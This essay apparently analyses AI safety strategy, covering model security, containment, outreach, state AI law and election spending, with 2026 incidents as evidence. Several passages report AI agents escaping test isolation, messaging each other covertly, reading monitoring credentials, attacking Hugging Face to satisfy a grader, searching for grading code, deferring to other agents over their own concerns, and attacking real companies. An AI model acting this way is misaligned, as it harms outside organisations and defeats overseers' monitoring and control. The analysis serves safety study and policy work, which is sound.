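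Larsen thought that tests of dangerous abilities would hold up better than tests of good behaviour, though both face the same pressure. One reason may be that companies also like to advertise what their models can do. OpenAI reported that its model Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company suspected that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor. A model that has already seen a test looks more dangerous, so this error at least leads to more caution.

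Tests of good behaviour err in the other direction. Astra never attacked surrounding systems in OpenAI's simulation of the July test, but OpenAI had trained it to stay within its permitted limits and had built the simulation around an incident the company already understood. The result is good evidence that Astra won't attack surrounding systems in similar conditions, but weaker evidence of how it will behave in situations nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that future incidents may look different.

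That report also describes AI agents trying to game a test, which Wentworth's argument about employees didn't cover. The agents in the July evaluation had to find hidden answers. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many agents found the right answer by cheating, but then read public documents suggesting that the grader would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include the check, so this couldn't have improved their scores.

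Training had probably made this more likely. OpenAI found that agents in one earlier training run searched their environment more and more often for hidden files and grading code, and sometimes received rewards for it. The company now trains models to report a broken or impossible task and stop. Wentworth advises rewarding people for not releasing a product that fails, and this training applies the same idea to models.

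### What security protects

A pause gives researchers time only as long as nobody steals the paused model. If a careful company is a year ahead and a rival steals its best model, the company loses its lead and the time it meant to spend on safety. The thief can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and has no obligation to use any alignment method discovered later. Supporters of the time-and-talent view therefore need good security as much as anyone.

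Karnofsky thought that a small number of highly effective security specialists could make a very large difference. He rejected the two usual objections, that protecting a model from a determined government was hopeless and that AI companies could simply hire ordinary security professionals. In response to the first, he argued that imperfect measures can make a theft take months, which may be long enough to matter. They also make it easier to catch the thief, and governments could retaliate. A thief might also have to rebuild much of the software and working methods around a model before getting its full benefit.

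Suppose a company needs to keep its model from being stolen for six months, and thieves have a 20% chance of stealing it in any month. The company has a 26% chance of succeeding. Reducing the monthly risk to 15% raises this to 38%, and reducing it to 5% raises it to 74%, so partial improvements in security are well worth having.

If three companies have equally dangerous models, each with a 20% monthly risk of theft, the chance that none is stolen over six months is about 2%. Cutting the monthly risk to 5% at one company raises that chance to about 5%, while cutting it at all three raises it to about 40%. A standard that applies to every developer may therefore improve security more than excellent work at one of them.

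A model that escapes its developer's control from inside the company's systems causes similar trouble. OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to bypass the company's barriers and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. Something close to this happened on a small scale in July 2026, when, according to Axios, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. If a model can interfere with monitoring, researchers can no longer trust what they learn by watching it, and extra months of study may be much less useful.

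### What the 2026 incidents showed about containment

OpenAI designed its cybersecurity evaluations so that the agents would work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI, the agents found flaws that let them leave messages for one another and reach the internet. They began dividing up the work and sharing their findings, and some pursued access and information that didn't help with their own tasks. Several agents refused to take part when they saw that others were attacking real systems. Some raised the same concern but went ahead after another agent told them to.

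An agent with only its own results may get stuck, but hundreds of agents can combine small discoveries. Security staff therefore can't judge a barrier only by whether one agent can get past it. Some agents were reluctant, but that gave no protection because the others could continue without them.

OpenAI ran the evaluations without the protections that customers' models have, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also found that adding the instructions and software used in its public product could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

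These are the company's own retrospective estimates, and it had improved its monitors knowing what to look for. Even so, the estimates suggest that the coverage of its safeguards was a bigger problem than their quality. They also show that testing for dangerous abilities can be one of the most dangerous things a company does with a model, because an accurate test requires staff to remove the model's restrictions.

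Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs found three incidents, all involving the test environment of an outside evaluation company, Irregular. A summary of press coverage in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes them to misconfigured environments, which let the models reach real organisations from tests that should have been simulations.

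The three models behaved differently once there was evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real but continued, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. In the third incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them.

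Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, another thousand similar, independent runs would have only about a 2% chance of producing even one. So a short series of tests can miss behaviour that is almost certain to appear once a company runs a model on a large scale. The rate depends on how often an environment is misconfigured as well as on the model, so it is a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere.

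Anthropic and OpenAI need different fixes. Anthropic could prevent many similar incidents by checking that each test environment is closed. OpenAI's staff believed their environment was closed, but the agents got through anyway. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think that better security alone won't prevent a repeat as agents become more capable. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the break-in as much a failure of alignment as of security. This supports Karnofsky's doubts that anyone could ever build an environment that would contain AI far beyond human ability. It also means that security can give alignment researchers more time but can't replace their work.

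### Decisions that changed and decisions that did not

The clearest success for a standard was OpenAI's decision on 7 August to tighten its controls on Astra and pause some internal work. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had concluded only the night before that Astra might have reached the Critical level. The break-in would probably have led to some of these changes anyway, but one can be traced to the threshold. OpenAI says the result led it to extend its new monitoring from training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools.

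Because of this result, OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, with plans to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted this would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own weaknesses. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with a cyberattack, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would still give an attacker a 59% chance of at least one answer, so OpenAI also monitors for misuse and restricts access.

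According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, as the most capable model it had ever made broadly available. The framework allowed this despite the threshold, because it permits release once the company judges that its safeguards are sufficient. But OpenAI itself had written the threshold, run most of the tests, and chosen and judged the safeguards. It had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the rewrite on 18 August, when Astra was already close to that level.

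Several warnings before the break-in had led to much smaller changes. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged the same kind of activity, but Axios reports that the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. Security staff repaired the service and removed the stolen access, but the people in charge didn't know about the agents' communication, and the evaluations resumed. Within days, the agents had found a new way to exchange messages.

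Detection had worked at least twice, so more tests would not have fixed this. Nobody had a clear duty to stop the evaluation when a warning came, or to tell the people who could stop it. OpenAI has since added a rule that when its monitoring system raises an alert of the most serious kind, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is easy to write, and is a good example of supporting work that needs no research breakthrough. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release. These would close the gap that the July agents went through if the company applies them consistently.

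It is harder to find a decision that the law changed. OpenAI's posts about its August delays cite the break-in and the company's own framework, but no legal duty. Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. This suggests that an honest public account of an incident can make other companies cautious sooner than a rule would, at least when they have the same problem. Anthropic in turn encouraged other developers to search their own records.

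Outsiders had little power to check what OpenAI published. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two people from METR and one from Redwood Research. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The May observation, the June alert and the outage in early July all came before then, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of how staff handled those warnings.

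According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require investigators to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted the law to require such access after any sufficiently serious incident, as it does for American air accidents. Under such a law, OpenAI could no longer choose which week investigators may examine.

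## Communication and relations with regulators

Talking to people typically lowers the risk from AI in steps: an audience learns something, a particular person then makes a different decision, and the decision holds under pressure. For example, a law that opens an AI company's records to investigators needs legislators who understand its purpose and still vote for it after the company lobbies them. If a campaign has a 50% chance of reaching the right person, a 20% chance of changing that person's mind, and a 50% chance that the new decision lasts, it will work one time in 20. A larger audience raises only the first of these probabilities.

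### Whom to persuade

In his discussion with Larsen about buying time, Wentworth said he thought 80% of the value lay in identifying which people need to make which decisions and then contacting them. He compared this to selling software to hospitals by finding out who decides on purchases at each one and approaching those people, instead of advertising in medical magazines. For regulation, that means finding the people who will draft a law, cast the deciding votes and enforce it, rather than trying to start a giant political movement. He thought that making random employees of AI companies more worried might do some good, but could not plausibly do a great deal.

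Larsen could not say which decisions OpenAI would need to make, because they depended on events nobody could foresee. He therefore wanted to raise understanding across the company. In his example, an ordinary employee who runs safety tests notices from a graph that a model in training is rapidly becoming far more capable than any human. The employee stops the run and shows the graph to the company's leaders. They warn DeepMind, and both companies pause and use the AI they already have to work on alignment.

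Larsen fully agreed with Wentworth that going to the key decision-makers achieves more for the same effort, but he thought their decisions were so important that even indirect influence was worth having. Wentworth granted that OpenAI, which Larsen believed had about 100 employees, was small enough for someone to talk to all of them. He also accepted that a company probably can't become competent at handling catastrophic risk unless most of its staff understand that risk, but he doubted that outsiders could bring this about. He thought that organisations of more than about 100 people almost never act sensibly as a whole, and that improvement usually comes when a new organisation replaces the old one. He also warned that people persuaded to worry about AI may respond in unhelpful ways, as Elon Musk's worry had led him to fund OpenAI.

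One reader saw a practical problem with approaching powerful people first, since they are harder to reach and more guarded, and conversations with ordinary researchers are good practice. The reader would rather have one manager who understood how hard alignment is than five who decided to delay publishing some results by six months, because that one manager would go on to make decisions that no campaigner could list in advance.

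Events at OpenAI in 2026 fit parts of both accounts. In June, staff on duty saw an alert about the agents' activity and let the evaluation continue. In Larsen's story, a similar situation ends well, and better understanding might have changed the outcome at OpenAI. OpenAI's later rule on when staff must pause is closer to Wentworth's approach, because it specifies in advance who must do what.

Ordinary employees also changed an executive's decision. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of giving another $25 million to a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, amid massive objections from staff. Any list of decision-makers would have included Brockman, but his colleagues may have been the only people who could persuade him.

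### MIRI's turn to the public

MIRI concluded in 2020 that the research programme it had begun three years earlier had largely failed. In 2024 it put policy and communication ahead of research, explaining that the whole alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better. It thought its remaining research was unlikely to succeed in time unless policy gave the field more years.

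MIRI had also become more hopeful about persuasion. Yudkowsky's March 2023 piece in TIME was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year, the leader of the US Senate opened a meeting on AI by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI still considered policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than any other plan it knew of.

One person at MIRI publicly disagreed, arguing that research was the organisation's greater strength in the longer run. They expected technical arguments aimed at government advisers, regulators and company decision-makers to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader of the announcement feared that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

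MIRI chose to be blunt, although several people had told Duleba, its communications manager, to be more diplomatic and build up credibility. She gave three reasons. Many other organisations already take the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but water the message down in public. Audiences are tired of ordinary political talk and notice when someone is manipulating them. Most importantly, she thought only the full message could motivate measures as drastic as those MIRI asks for. She expected a politician who half understands the danger to trade the measure away in the usual bargaining, but not one who believes the technology will kill their own children. MIRI accepts that it will persuade fewer people at first, in the hope that those it does persuade will stick to their decisions.

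MIRI's main audience is policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trust, especially those with experience in national security, and then the general public. Duleba accepted that some people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it. She ruled out organising protests or building frightening demonstrations, because neither suits MIRI's strengths and other groups already do both. She also found it hard to hire people who write very well, argue validly and share MIRI's outlook, so even a strategy meant to gain time for researchers was short of people with other skills. It seemed easier to explain AI risk to a good writer than to teach good writing to someone who already agreed with MIRI.

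Bluntness doesn't help with someone who understands the message and rejects it. A critic of Duleba's post put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, against the 80% or more that he attributed to several people at MIRI. He complained that they argue mostly by analogy and make no predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. Others replied that people can sometimes foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps towards it, as when some expected humans to fly because birds do. The complaint still matters for MIRI's plan, because policymakers who can't judge the argument themselves will ask experts, and the experts disagree.

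In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. Its endorsers included the economist Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. In a critical review in Asterisk, Clara Collier wrote that the book left premises unexplained and that Yudkowsky and Soares had reached the same conclusions as in 2008, although the technology had changed completely. A MIRI employee replied that the argument had always depended only on how capable the AI is and how precisely anyone can set its goals, not on how developers build it.

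At the end of 2025, MIRI reported that millions of people had seen interviews with the two authors and that several members of Congress had said the book affected their thinking. It said it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and that it wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments work. For 2026, it planned to produce less new material and help others explain the danger to their own audiences. Its governance team, which had drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, planned to turn the idea into detailed steps that politicians could take up.

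### What messages change

The public already supported regulation before most of this work could have had an effect. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a Gallup poll from October 2025 in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In Britain, 89% wanted an independent regulator with real powers, and only 15% thought there was enough regulation. Yet over the same period the American government removed barriers for the industry, Britain's AI bill stalled, and the European Union delayed parts of its AI Act. People can tell a pollster they want regulation without giving anything up, and a minister who ignores them may lose no votes if they care more about other issues.

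In NBC's November 2026 exit poll, two-thirds of American voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The polls used different questions, so together they don't show a trend. NDTV Profit links the growing concern to a backlash against data centres and a series of cyberattacks that used AI. Safety campaigners may have added to it, but a poll can't separate their influence from that of a nearby data centre.

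A researcher can test whether a message changes opinions by showing it to people chosen at random and comparing their answers with those of people who saw something else. Reliably detecting a rise in support from 50% to 55% requires about 1,600 people in each group, and finding out whether the change lasts requires a second survey weeks later. A British group ran a large study of messages meant to raise alarm about AI. According to *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, the claim that AI will cause human extinction largely failed, while warnings about AI in warfare and about the environment did better. This summary comes from an opponent who celebrates the failure. If the summary is accurate, it is evidence against using MIRI's message to reach the general public, though not necessarily against using it to reach a senator's national security adviser.

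Some campaigners have already drawn a similar lesson. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that people who worry about lost jobs, cyberattacks and mass surveillance can come to worry about the larger danger of losing control of AI. The Future of Life Institute pays online creators to make videos about AI safety, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the institute has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. Some of the videos leave out the worst forecasts and instead explain how fast AI is improving or show existing systems behaving unexpectedly.

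Messages that worry people may lead them to make decisions that campaigners consider wrong. In 2026, 43 American cities voted to restrict data centres, but if the companies build them elsewhere, the votes do nothing to prevent takeover. Campaigners testing messages should therefore ask people whether they support a particular measure, such as independent audits or a limit on training, as well as whether they feel more worried.

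The break-even rule for buying time gives a rough idea of how much outreach would have to achieve. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 on all its work. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, that money would pay for about 35 more of them. In a field of 1,000 researchers, 35 person-years equal about 13 days of everybody's time. A year of MIRI's work therefore needs to delay dangerous AI by about 13 days on average to match hiring researchers as good as the present ones. A 10% chance of causing a six-month delay would be enough, but a bestselling book would contribute to that only if it changed people's decisions.

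### An Illinois law from draft to signature

Lawmaking is better documented than persuasion, and the Illinois law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 315, had two instructive predecessors. In California, Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt became the main target of Silicon Valley lobbyists in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then set up a group of experts whose work helped to prepare a narrower bill, SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. To meet objections, the bill's backers dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and exempted developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from the strictest duties, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed that version. New York's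 legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was removed after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

In February, Illinois Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed a first bill on frontier AI, *SB3312* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). In April, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing bills about what should happen when AI causes a disaster, as Munis (2026) reported in Fortune. On 13 May, Edly-Allen announced SB 315, which followed the California and New York laws but also required yearly outside audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour of it.

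At the committee hearings, Scott Wisor of the non-profit Secure AI told senators that three leading companies' own evaluations had found that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. The Republican leader, John Curran, objected that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Within about a week, amendments specified who could carry out an audit, what it should cover and how to protect trade secrets. They also postponed the deadline by a year, to 2028, and made clear that the law created no new civil liability. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the changes followed requests from Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. Turning Curran's objection into a legal definition required someone who knew enough about auditing AI companies and whom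 both parties would listen to.

The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May. According to the Daily Herald, the House passed it unanimously. Several technology associations still opposed it, saying certified auditors and agreed standards did not yet exist, and a group representing start-ups feared the legal costs. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, less than eight weeks after Edly-Allen announced it.

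The audit requirement survived in Illinois after failing in two other states. Anthropic's support can't be the whole explanation, because the company had also supported SB 53, which lost its audit requirement. OpenAI also supported the Illinois bill, so opponents could hardly claim that the leading developers found it unworkable. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that OpenAI supported the bill because the company wanted matching state laws to add up to a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". Good relations between advocates, legislators and companies probably helped most with the bill's details and how quickly it passed, while the companies' interests determined how far the law could go.

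The bill was fairly limited, since the audits check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is any good. This is the sort of compromise that led MIRI to choose bluntness. Even so, the process fits Wentworth's advice about regulation well. The bill's supporters dealt with one sponsor, a committee, a sceptical party leader and the agency that would have to run the system, and they didn't need a mass movement.

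### Money in the 2026 elections

A legislator who votes for such a law may have to defend the vote against well-funded opponents. In August 2025, Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a new network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections. Fortune (2025) reported that the network started with $100 million and intended to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding AI back. Eth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, had expected the AI industry to become about as dominant in politics as the cryptocurrency industry, which had used the same method. He thought the outlook changed when people worried about AI set up a rival, Public First. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's main group raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups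 pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

The two networks met in a Democratic primary in New York in June, where Alex Bores, the author of the state's AI law, was running for Congress. He lost. NDTV Profit gives these totals after the November elections:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Total spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
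| Spending on Bores | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races still undecided |

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), both networks also largely stayed out of the general elections, so neither can take much credit for the November results.

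The money also bought less loyalty than its donors might have hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then backed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Public First's winners could change their minds too, though some, such as Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, have records that make this less likely. A few members who know how to draft such a law may have disproportionate influence, because colleagues who have never thought about AI will ask them what to do.

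### Leicht's criticism

The most detailed criticism of this political strategy is Anton Leicht's 2026 essay *The Flood*. Leicht, who wants AI safety legislation to succeed, expected employees of AI companies to become very rich when their companies went public, and many of them to spend money on politics. He argued that only a few organisations in Washington could use this money, and that they were "overcommitted to this one bet".

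The safety groups are betting that they can defeat weak federal bills now and get a better one later, because they believe time is on their side. They have also joined trade unions, child-safety groups and populists of both parties in an alliance to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. Leicht's main example is a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strongest state rules on frontier AI into federal law and given more money to the government's AI testing centre. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that left out the bill's safety provisions, including one that ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

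Leicht admitted that he liked the bill and that it would probably have failed anyway, but he was more concerned about what other politicians would learn. A member of Congress who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the alliance about copyright or privacy may decide that proposing anything new will only bring an attack ad. Concentrated spending also gives opponents a clear target. In the Bores race, Leading the Future spent about half as much as Public First and got the result it wanted. Leicht thought that such fights were persuading candidates to avoid AI altogether.

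He proposed many separate groups, each able to speak to a different part of politics, from national security conservatives to the populist left. The safety movement would lose some control, because experienced political staff won't take tactical instructions from donors. He also accepted that the groups would sometimes fight one another.

Leicht himself gave the opposing argument that money spent outside the alliance is wasted, because Democrats will lead on technology regulation and no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. He replied that extra money achieves the most when it first gives a politician a reason to care and a message that fits their voters. After that, he argued, it goes into expensive election fights, where it achieves little.

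The campaign's leaders read the New York result differently. In remarks republished by Encode, an advocacy group, Public First's co-leader Brad Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" for the wider movement. He said the loss had shown how much money the movement could raise, and that pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Encode's Nathan Calvin thought politicians no longer feared Leading the Future. Brockman's cancelled donation gives some support to both views. If they are right, Public First's $15 million protected legislators who received none of it.

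The November results support the first half of the bet, since voters had turned against AI and dozens of Democrats won on anti-technology platforms. The second half looks more doubtful because, although Democrats took the House, a federal law still needs 60 votes in the Senate and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Those votes have to include Republicans, who have little reason to join an alliance that campaigned against their party's donors. Public First did back some Republicans, including Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced a bill on testing AI for nuclear risks. But critics who replied to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* accused Public First of supporting conservatives with no real commitment to AI safety and of alienating the left by spending in contested primaries.

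## Where the activities work against each other

A campaigner who calls AI companies reckless and an auditor who needs their cooperation may both want safer AI, but each can make the other's job harder. More activities leave room for more of these conflicts, since four activities form six pairs and ten form 45. Karnofsky wrote in a footnote to his 2023 essay that nearly every attempt to make the arrival of powerful AI go better also risks making it go much worse. He added that people who have done a lot of good may also have done harm, for example by drawing attention to AI.

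### Honest inquiry and influence

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued against mixing research with persuasion in a comment on the 2022 essay by Larsen and colleagues. He called the comment a quick rant and said he had probably put some points too strongly. He thought a group can organise fairly safely around shared standards of reasoning, but that a community which spent most of its time on something like political advocacy "would very quickly go insane". He argued that advocates can often gain power by exaggerating or lying, and that if they do, people of high integrity will stay away, and both the public and the advocates will become confused about what alignment means. He especially didn't want young people to spend their first few years in the field convincing others.

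Habryka thought outreach to machine-learning researchers had already done some of this damage. To get those researchers to listen, people had reshaped their worries about alignment to fit ordinary machine-learning papers. Some readers came away thinking that alignment means teaching a model moral philosophy, or that a little human feedback would solve it. This was a direct criticism of Larsen and colleagues' plan, because papers that tie theoretical worries to real systems were among the things they most wanted.

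Larsen and colleagues had partly answered it in the essay. They thought a core set of claims was well supported, such as the claim that a system may exploit flaws in how its developers reward it. They also thought most machine-learning researchers had never seriously engaged with these claims. They expected outreach to reveal their own mistakes too, because outsiders raise objections that people who already agree do not.

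Another reader asked why the community couldn't sacrifice a little integrity to win political power and resume normal standards once the world was safe. Habryka replied that events might become at least as confusing as the Covid-19 pandemic, so people would have compromised their judgement when they most needed it. He had also seen smart people avoid the hard parts of alignment by persuading themselves that making AI more capable was useful, and he expected lower standards to make this worse. A movement with billions of dollars also attracts people who want to redirect the money, and it is less able to resist them once its members stop trusting one another. He ended with a story in which someone pays Gandhi to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to commit murder, which leaves him with less reason to refuse a second pill.

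Karnofsky also puts a high value on a community's ability to reason well, but sees drawbacks to ranking it above everything else. Open discussion can spread dangerous information, help people with bad intentions, and put off people who might have been useful. He concluded, reluctantly, that harm to a community's reasoning is usually a very strong objection to a plan but doesn't automatically rule it out.

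Habryka and Karnofsky disagree less than they seem to, because Habryka worries mostly about people saying false things, while the problems Karnofsky describes come mostly from people saying true things carelessly. A researcher can keep a dangerous detail private, or be tactful with a regulator, without misleading anybody. Selective omission is harder to judge. When a safety group ran advertisements against Representative Trahan's AI bill and left out the bill's safety provisions, it did roughly what Habryka had predicted advocates would do.

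Speaking frankly can get in the way of other safety work. MIRI accepts that it may lose some access because of its blunt messages. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, interviewed in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026), left a communications job at the UK AI Security Institute so that she could speak her mind. One person can rarely campaign frankly in public while working for a government body, which needs its staff to be discreet.

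Habryka also doubted that making people more concerned about safety would lead to better decisions. A reader replied that safety culture, unlike vague concern, includes constantly looking for ways things could fail and letting new information travel through the whole organisation. Habryka thought these habits were ordinary sanity, and that slogans about safety wouldn't produce them. OpenAI's failure to pass on warnings before the Hugging Face break-in supports the reader's claim that such habits matter, though outsiders may not be able to instil them.

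### Warnings that attract builders

Habryka feared that warnings would draw people into building AI, because listeners would want a say in how such a powerful technology is used.

Elon Musk is the standard example of how outreach might backfire. In his discussion with Larsen about buying time, Wentworth called him one of the first "successes" in convincing a prominent person that AI might be catastrophic. Musk decided the danger was that too few people would have access to the technology, and co-founded OpenAI in 2015 intending to make its models openly available. Wentworth said it was not uncommon to think that this had plausibly hurt humanity's chances more than all other efforts to spread the word had helped them. He also mentioned the fear that a worried American government would race to build AGI before China.

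A reader thought Wentworth had picked a convenient example and asked whether Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds much AI safety work, was a counterexample. The reader also noted that Musk became convinced as early as 2014, when the evidence about AI looked very different.

We can't estimate from two people how often a warning backfires, but a rare failure can outweigh many successes. Suppose ten rich people hear the warning. Nine of them each pay for work that delays dangerous AI by two days, and the tenth starts a company that brings it a month closer. The net effect is that dangerous AI arrives about 12 days sooner. However, we don't know how much of OpenAI's effect to attribute to the warning, since other people might have founded a similar company a year or two later.

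The risk also depends on the audience. Larsen agreed that convincing people could do harm as well as good, and preferred to talk to companies that were already working towards AGI. Their staff have long known that AI may be powerful, so the danger is the only part of a warning that could be new to them. By 2026 most investors also knew that AI may be powerful, so a warning was much less likely to lead to another OpenAI than it had been in 2014. Governments are the main exception, because they could still enter the race on a far larger scale.

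The biggest warning of 2026 mostly led to calls for restraint. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were racing to build something that could destroy humanity. The economics writer Noah Smith describes the response in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on the risk, Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years, and Amodei called for a slower pace, and Musk and others quickly agreed. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, apparently a reprint of a British newspaper report, says that volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI, a confederation of campaign groups, had doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning.

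This is fairly good evidence that a public warning can now produce more opposition than enthusiasm, but much weaker evidence that warnings reliably work. Smith points out that since 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and several others had left AI companies with similar messages and attracted far less attention. Coxon spoke soon after the Hugging Face attack and a famous mathematical result by an AI, either of which may have made people ready to listen.

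### Working at a careful AI company

Someone who joins an AI company may improve its decisions but also help it build dangerous AI sooner. The companies had a lot to improve in 2022. Larsen and colleagues guessed that if OpenAI or DeepMind built AGI within a few years, each of the safety measures Karnofsky had proposed would have only about a 20% chance of being used. But Habryka thought that talented people who had joined such companies to gain influence had mainly sped up AGI and had changed the companies' direction very little.

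We can estimate the harm with the figures from the debate about delay. If 30,000 people develop AI, an average developer who works for five years brings dangerous AI forward by about an hour and a half. A field of 1,000 alignment researchers then loses about two months of one person's work. A developer 60 times as productive brings dangerous AI forward by almost four days, and the field loses ten years of one person's work. The loss is smaller if the company would otherwise have hired somebody nearly as good. An ordinary engineer therefore needs to improve the company's decisions only slightly to make up for the harm, but an exceptional researcher who works on capabilities needs to improve them a lot. Someone who joins the safety team may do hardly any of this harm, unless safer models also let the company move faster.

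In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander started an argument about whether worried employees should quit. He used the name SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") for the view that they should, and that a worried company or country should stop even if its rivals carry on. Mowshowitz summarised and criticised his post in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

Alexander most wants a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. Since he thinks a pause probably won't happen, he also wants to protect Plan C, in which the most careful companies build powerful AI first, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before a careless rival catches up. If everyone who worries about alignment leaves these companies, Plan C will depend on people who don't worry about it.

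Whether this is a good reason to stay depends on how promising Plan C is. As an invented example, suppose a worldwide pause has a 10% chance of happening and would lead to a good outcome 95% of the time. Suppose also that a wave of resignations would double the chance of a pause to 20% but make Plan C less likely to work.

| Chance that Plan C works, before and after the resignations | Chance of a good outcome before | Chance of a good outcome after |
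|---|---|---|
| 60%, falling to 50% | 63.5% | 59% |
| 60%, falling to 58% | 63.5% | 65.4% |
| 10%, falling to 5% | 18.5% | 23% |

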